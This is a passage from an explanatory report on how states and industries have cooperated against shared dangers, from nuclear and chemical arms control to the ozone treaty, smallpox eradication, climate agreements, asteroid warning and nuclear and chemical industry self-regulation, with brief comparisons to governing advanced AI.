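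President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material. This would have come close to the authority Russell had wanted a year earlier, though without an army. Baruch added "condign punishments" for violators, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

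Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any, so it would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Under Baruch's order, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors and stopped their own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

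The veto caused the most argument in public. Time reported that some delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". The clause's practical importance is doubtful, since punishing the Soviet Union would probably have meant war whether or not it had a veto. Baruch conceded in the same speech that no safeguards were guaranteed to stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

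Baruch also treated suggested changes almost as insults, according to Time, and pressed for an early vote that most of the twelve governments on the UN's atomic commission did not want. On 30 December, ten of them voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko's main objections, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946), were that the plan didn't place the authority within the Security Council's system, that its veto clause amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that it didn't ban the weapons first. The Soviets could block the plan in the Security Council, and the U.S. Department of Energy considers it effectively dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

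Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for leaving it out. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

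*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of scholarship on this history, finds that scholars mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning. One study it covers concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. More hopefully, the review also finds that a disruptive technology can briefly widen what is politically possible. Ten governments voted to hand atomic weapons to an international body, although only one of them had any.

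### Inspection instead of ownership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but owns no mines or enrichment plants. Its main inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The bargain is unequal, but no state had to disarm first, so it avoided the dispute that defeated the Baruch Plan.

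The inspections, or safeguards, work much like an audit. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should then have 110. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody moves anything between visits. If they find only 102 kilograms, 8 are missing, which the agency assumes might be enough for a bomb. The method is harder to use at bigger plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, so inspectors there depend more on the cameras and seals.

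An audit also can't find material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust samples for traces of enriched uranium.

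In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The difference between Kennedy's fear and the outcome can't all be credited to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy was warning about what might happen if nobody acted, and many countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

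### Small groups of suppliers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven exporting countries, including both superpowers, began meeting in London to agree on what they would not sell. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from Western supplies. It has grown from 15 members to 42 countries and the European Union, and its members control exports of chemicals, dangerous microbes and the equipment for handling them.

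Neither group has a treaty or a secretariat of its own. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's paperwork, and Australian officials run the Australia Group. Members decide by consensus and apply the rules through their own export laws.

The groups try to stop members from undercutting each other's export refusals. If one country refuses to sell a centrifuge part to a suspicious buyer, a firm in another country can sell it instead, so the first country loses the sale and the buyer still gets the part. Members therefore tell each other when they refuse an export, and the others agree to consult before approving a similar one. This works until outsiders can make the part too, after which it gives little protection.

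China was outside both groups in 2003. By then, the Bush administration had imposed sanctions on Chinese organisations eight times for transferring goods related to missiles and chemical weapons to Pakistan and Iran (Congressional Research Service 2003). China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has since used the consensus rule to keep India out. The groups are therefore lean but not really open, because a state that accepts all the rules still needs every member's consent to join.

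The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) comes closer to a lean, open alliance. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because they had no legal ground to seize the cargo. The United States and ten other countries founded the initiative the next year to intercept such shipments, and more than 100 governments have endorsed its principles. It has no headquarters, budget or votes, and each country decides whether to take part in an operation. It gives members no new right to board ships at sea, so they rely on their existing powers in port or on the consent of the country where the ship is registered.

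### Who deserves credit for the BBC China?

The initiative's most famous success is the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, though the initiative may not deserve the credit. In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying the parts from the Persian Gulf. According to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, German officials contacted the shipping company and a US Navy ship escorted the vessel to port. Investigators found several thousand components for enriching uranium. The black-market network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had ordered them from a factory in Malaysia, which was not in the suppliers' group.

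Libya renounced its weapons programmes two months later. Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, credited the initiative with stopping the shipment, and John Bolton, the official in charge of arms control, thought the seizure might have been decisive for Libya. But John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told the Arms Control Association that the operation was "separate" from the initiative (*Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*). Foreign officials who knew about the operation also disputed that it was part of the initiative.

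The seizure's effect on Libya is uncertain too. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reported that secret talks had been under way for six months by then, but Libya had not set a date for inspectors to visit. Inspectors arrived within two weeks of the seizure. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* argues that the seizure showed Libya how much Western governments knew and left its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, less room to bargain. The seizure therefore probably sped up a decision that Gaddafi was already considering.

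Italy, Germany, Britain and the United States were founding members of the initiative, but as close allies with good intelligence services, they could have done the same without it. The rest of its record is hard to judge. In an early review, BASIC, a security think tank, counted at least ten training exercises but noted that governments rarely announced an interception. Two former Bush administration officials later claimed "dozens of interdictions", as the Arms Control Association reported in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, but outsiders can't check that number or know how many shipments got through.

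### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Each bans a whole class of weapon, and nearly every state belongs to both, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the biological treaty's three sponsors, but it expanded its weapons programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people came to work on it, and engineers prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. When an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people near a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the government blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

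The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections. Talks on adding one failed in 2001 because the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats but could expose companies' secrets and American research on defence against biological attack. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the Council took no action.

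Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

Members have still broken the treaty. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but hid part of its programme and kept using chlorine and sarin. In 2018 Russian operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reprints a letter in which the chemical weapons expert Gregory Koblenz and 18 others cite almost 14,000 reported incidents of Russia using chemicals as weapons in Ukraine since 2022. These mostly involve riot control agents and chloropicrin,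 which are far less deadly than nerve agents. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because finding nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

The chemical treaty has a better record than the biological one, partly because of its inspectors and partly because chemical weapons are easier to count. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, and the tanks and shells are hard to hide, whereas a biologist can destroy every culture in a laboratory and regrow the stock from one hidden vial. It also helped that the superpowers had agreed in 1990, before the treaty existed, to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which many officers considered of little military use. But inspections still matter, since the Soviet Union was able to run a biological weapons programme under a treaty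 that gives nobody the right to inspect.

| | Members | Staff | How members decide | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 180 | About 2,500 | A board of 35 states can vote | Inspectors |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 in 1975, 48 now | None of its own | Consensus | Nobody |
| Australia Group | 15 in 1985, 42 and the EU now | A few Australian officials | Consensus | Nobody |
| PSI | 11 in 2003, over 100 now | None | Each government for itself | Nobody |
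| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 | Four | Consensus | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | About 500 | A council of 41 states can vote | Inspectors |

A treaty with inspectors depends on funding. The OPCW has a budget of $90 million, and Koblenz and the other signatories wrote in September 2026 that the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for the year. The organisation's financial advisers had warned in July that it might have to cancel inspections within weeks. It was then working in Syria, where its experts had confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons from the fallen Assad government. By September, Syrian teams had destroyed just over half of them under OPCW supervision.

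The Biological Weapons Convention costs little to run, and its members are still discussing whether to strengthen it. A working group has spent four years on seven subjects, including verification, and must report to a review conference in 2027. After its August session it had only five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a body to review new science but remained far apart on exports. Some governments wanted easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse exports. The Australia Group takes essentially the same position as those insisting on a right to refuse, so a club that protects its members' exports from misuse can also make the wider treaty harder to improve.

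### Nuclear limits in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits, and the US government wanted a new agreement that included China.

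On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations on limits had begun. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, points out that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

The NPT's members also failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in May, for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure to a dispute between the United States, which insisted on criticising Iran, and Iran, which wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The treaty remains in force, and its members' obligations are unchanged.

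Iran is a more serious problem for the inspectors. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA planned to inspect the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the day of the planned inspection, and the United States joined in later that month. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

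The agency has also lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing began. At 60 percent enrichment, this contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The agency assumes that 25 kilograms of that isotope might be enough for one weapon, so with further enrichment the stock could supply about ten.

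By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) quotes Western governments as seeing no technical reason for the delay. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports the reply of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that blaming Iran for the interruption confuses the victim with the aggressor. Both sides can be partly right. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but the attacks ended the inspections that had been the main source of reliable information about its uranium.

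### Design or great-power pressure?

The interests of the most powerful states could explain much of this record, even without the institutions. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT together because neither wanted more nuclear powers. In the 1970s the United States was able to force Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their bomb programmes because both depended on it for defence. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia, Syria's ally, wanted to prevent them.

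Pressure also explains some of the exceptions. In the 1980s the United States largely overlooked Pakistan's bomb programme because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviets in Afghanistan. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow nuclear trade with India, although suppliers had formed the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

Even so, governments need to know which states to put pressure on, and inspectors have often been able to tell them. In 1992, inspectors' samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. This gave other governments years of warning, but they failed to stop the programme. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, an even clearer case, limited the country to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to less than 4 percent. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States left the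 deal in 2018 anyway. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021.

The great powers are the hardest case for either explanation. Nobody could force the Soviet Union to stop making biological weapons, and nobody has forced Russia to stop using chemicals as weapons in Ukraine. Yet the two superpowers that distrusted each other in 1946 later destroyed thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents while foreign inspectors watched. They did so when both wanted the cuts and each could see that the other was making them. A central body could not have compelled them, and a treaty without inspectors would have left each unsure what the other had kept.

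## How have states cooperated on ozone, climate, disease and asteroids?

States have had mixed results in cooperating even against dangers that have little to do with their armies. They have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have eradicated smallpox. But they emit far more greenhouse gas than they did when climate negotiations began, and in the COVID-19 pandemic most rich countries bought vaccines for themselves first.

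### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. High in the atmosphere these chemicals release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, according to ACHR News, a refrigeration trade magazine. The treaty's first target was to halve CFC production by 1998.

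The treaty took effect once at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs and related chemicals had ratified it, so it began as a fairly small coalition with large members. The United States had good reason to act even on its own. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that limits on CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2165, and that the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country took part.

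Members of the Montreal Protocol used trade bans and payments to persuade other countries to join. Members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that this was meant to keep companies from moving their factories to non-member countries. Because members made most of the world's CFCs, a country that stayed out also risked losing its suppliers.

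China and India still stayed out at first, because they didn't want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. Developing countries already had more time to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover their extra costs as well. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs the fund, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier contributions. The fund has lasted 35 years, although Nordhaus feared that payments would make a coalition unstable. This is perhaps because leaving would also expose a country to the trade limits.

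The Montreal Protocol has only a small secretariat, but its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, provided that majorities of both rich and developing countries agree. Unusually for a treaty, the change binds every member without new ratifications. In practice, members have made these decisions by consensus. In 1990 they replaced the original target of halving CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the rich countries' deadline to 1996.

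Controlling a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The members adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the level of these chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000. The agency expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

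The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica. A scientist who measured the hole estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

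Anyone with the right instruments can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists found that the banned chemical CFC-11 was declining too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. But few monitoring stations cover the Global South, and in 2026 the treaty's members couldn't agree on terms for new ones. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. This exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the assumption was wrong.

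### Kyoto and Paris

Like the ozone treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but it did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Rich countries promised to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted them, and the United States, then the largest emitter, signed the protocol but never ratified it.

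All 36 countries that participated fully in the Kyoto Protocol met their commitments. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) checked the final figures in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* and found that nine of the countries emitted slightly more than their targets allowed, but made up the difference by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Some of the success took little effort, because emissions in eastern Europe had collapsed with communist industry. The 36 countries as a group would have met their target even without that collapse.

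Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. The treaty's penalty required a country to make up the missing cuts, plus 30 percent, in the next period. Canada avoided this by withdrawing two weeks before the first period ended. Global emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries that had no targets. As Barrett's model suggests, the treaty's main weakness was participation rather than compliance.

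The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by having each write its own pledge. Governments must report on their progress and submit a new pledge every five years, but there is no penalty for missing one. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other government has followed it out. The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to Harvard EELP, a law school programme that tracks US policy. The United States will also leave the 1992 convention on which both climate treaties rest on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

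Emissions have grown more slowly since Paris. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that total carbon dioxide emissions grew 0.3 percent a year in the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before. It projects that fossil emissions will fall 0.4 percent in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. But total emissions, which include those from deforestation, are projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

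It is uncertain how much the Paris Agreement contributed to the slowdown. Solar panels became cheap largely because Germany subsidised them and China built huge factories, and both began before 2015. The agreement may have encouraged other governments to follow, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

The pledges also remain far too small. Global emissions must fall 45 percent by 2035 to keep peak warming below about 1.8 degrees and bring warming back to 1.5 degrees by 2100, according to a UN Environment Programme summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The latest pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. Current policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century. Keeping the pledges would reduce that only to about 2.6 degrees, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

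At the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, governments failed to agree on their main text, but smaller groups went ahead anyway. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries backed a goal of meeting 35 percent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. The group is open to new members and needs almost no staff, but it has nothing like the ozone treaty's trade limits, so members lose nothing if they miss the goal.

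### How a small unit helped to eradicate smallpox

In 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. WHO's members agreed the next year but provided little money. In 1966 they narrowly approved a more intensive programme, with about $2.4 million a year from WHO's budget. Smallpox was then infecting at least 10 million people a year and killing about 2 million.

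The American doctor Donald Henderson ran WHO's smallpox eradication programme from Geneva with a staff of about ten. Most of the workers belonged to national health services. The Soviet Union donated over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supported the campaign in some 20 countries of West and Central Africa. The two governments kept cooperating through the Vietnam War. WHO couldn't send a team into a country without its government's consent, so Henderson's unit relied on persuasion, money and technical help.

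At first the plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population wherever smallpox was common. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for this. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, and his team vaccinated the people around each one. This method, ring vaccination, stopped the outbreak and later became central to the eradication programme.

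Suppose each patient would infect five other people. Vaccinating 80 percent of the population would reduce this to one, so the outbreak would stop growing. Protecting four of the five would have the same effect, and it might take a few hundred doses around each patient instead of millions across the country. Vaccinating around each patient worked well against smallpox because patients had an unmistakable rash and rarely infected anyone before they became ill. The vaccine also protected people who received it within a few days of exposure.

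The intensive programme cost about $300 million, and the countries that had the disease paid roughly two-thirds of it. Eradication has saved more than $1 billion a year. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to keep out a disease it no longer had, so it quickly recovered its contribution. Some of the campaign's teams in India and Bangladesh vaccinated villagers by force.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The next year, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. WHO's members declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. Countries stopped vaccinating because of eradication, which made the virus more useful to the secret Soviet weapons programme.

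### Sharing vaccines and viruses

In 2020 WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

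Rich countries bought vaccines separately partly because COVAX planned at first to cover only about 20 percent of each country's population, and their governments wanted to vaccinate almost everyone. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so these governments signed contracts with several companies. COVAX raised money more slowly and found that other buyers had already reserved much of the early supply. It then depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021 the Indian government restricted exports of the institute's vaccine to deal with a surge of infections at home.

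One country can keep a dose of vaccine and leave another without, so vaccine doses are not a global public good and this was not a simple case of free riding. Joining COVAX meant sharing scarce doses, and the countries whose money it needed most could do better by buying their own. Many joined and also bought separately.

After COVID-19, WHO's members negotiated the Pandemic Agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025. The United States took part in the talks until January 2025, when President Trump ordered it to leave WHO, so it missed the end of the talks and the adoption. The agreement will legally bind the countries that ratify it, but it isn't in force. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 must then ratify it.

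The annex is meant to settle a dispute that predates COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share.

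Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. That September, they still disagreed about which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should cover, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. One of the agreement's architects was more worried about delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador said there had been considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new deadline is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

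Even a finished annex would mainly help the world respond to an outbreak. The agreement gives WHO's staff no authority over national laws, so they couldn't close a laboratory that was making a virus more dangerous.

### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

In February 2013, a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured well over a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. Later that year, UN members endorsed plans for two small groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories and can admit any that sign a statement of intent. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan how to deflect an asteroid. Neither group can give orders. NASA, the US space agency, pays for most of the search for dangerous asteroids, so other countries get much of their protection from the United States.

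The groups agreed in advance on when to act. The network issues a warning if an asteroid wider than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The planning group starts to study possible missions if an asteroid wider than 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city, and it might hit on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimates of the chance changed quickly:

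| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The rise was a normal result of more precise observations. Astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a narrow strip of space that included the Earth. If the strip is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. New observations might shorten the strip to 32 Earth widths. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 percent. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

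The network sent its warning on 29 January. The planning group soon discussed the asteroid and decided to wait for more observations before recommending a mission. Astronomers in many countries kept tracking it, and the estimates were public throughout, so the system worked as planned.

The case didn't test who would decide on a deflection. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. But a push too weak to make an asteroid miss the Earth could move the point of impact from one country to another. The planning group can only advise on such a choice, and Dufek thinks the world would need a sovereign at this stage.

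### What made the easy cases easy

The ozone treaty and the smallpox programme had several advantages that are scarcer for engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

| | Ozone | Smallpox | Asteroids | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it cheap to act? | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far | Safer laboratories are; giving up useful research may not be | No, if acting means slowing down |
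| Can others see the results? | Yes, in the air | Yes, by the rash | Yes, by telescope | Rarely | Only partly |
| Is there little military value? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Can a few countries do most of the work? | Yes, at first | No | Yes | No, as the skills spread | Yes, while few can build the best models |

Cheap substitutes for CFCs helped the ozone treaty succeed, but they were also partly a result of it. In 1987 companies had no good replacement for CFCs in many uses. The prospect of strict limits gave them a reason to look, and some electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Rules on dangerous biology might also encourage safer methods. A substitute for the most capable AI is harder to imagine, because the abilities that make it dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable.

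Polio shows how much harder a threat is to eliminate when it is hard to detect. Governments set out in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000 and still hadn't succeeded by 2025. Most people who catch it have no symptoms, so health workers can't find each case and vaccinate around it. A secret laboratory or a copied AI model could be at least as hard to find.

Ozone damage also built up slowly. The first target was too weak, but governments had time to measure the damage and tighten the limits within three years. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, before governments could correct a weak rule.

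## Can competing companies hold each other back?

Private companies made the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and a handful of companies now build the most capable AI models. Because there are so few AI companies at the frontier, they could in principle agree on limits much faster than governments can ratify a treaty. But a company that holds back alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. Several older industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results.

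### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and DNA

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December, American utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another accident at one company's plant could have ruined all the companies.

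Every utility with a reactor joined INPO. It sends teams, including engineers borrowed from other utilities, to examine and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but Rees says its president revealed them once a year to the assembled chief executives, which embarrassed the heads of badly run plants in front of their peers. The industry's own insurer also charged more for plants with poor grades.

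Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the management, and the top two executives left the next year. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it.

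Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. The utilities also had an advantage that few industries share. Most were regional monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose business to one that spent less.

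In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association for chemical companies, which compete with each other, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept codes of good practice, but for years no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

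King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies, using the US government's register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared members with non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

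Companies may have joined the programme to look responsible without doing much. But members differed from non-members to begin with, and they might have improved slowly anyway. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this and found a similar result. Members' plants produced about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. However, a separate study by the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care had cut accidents by about two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

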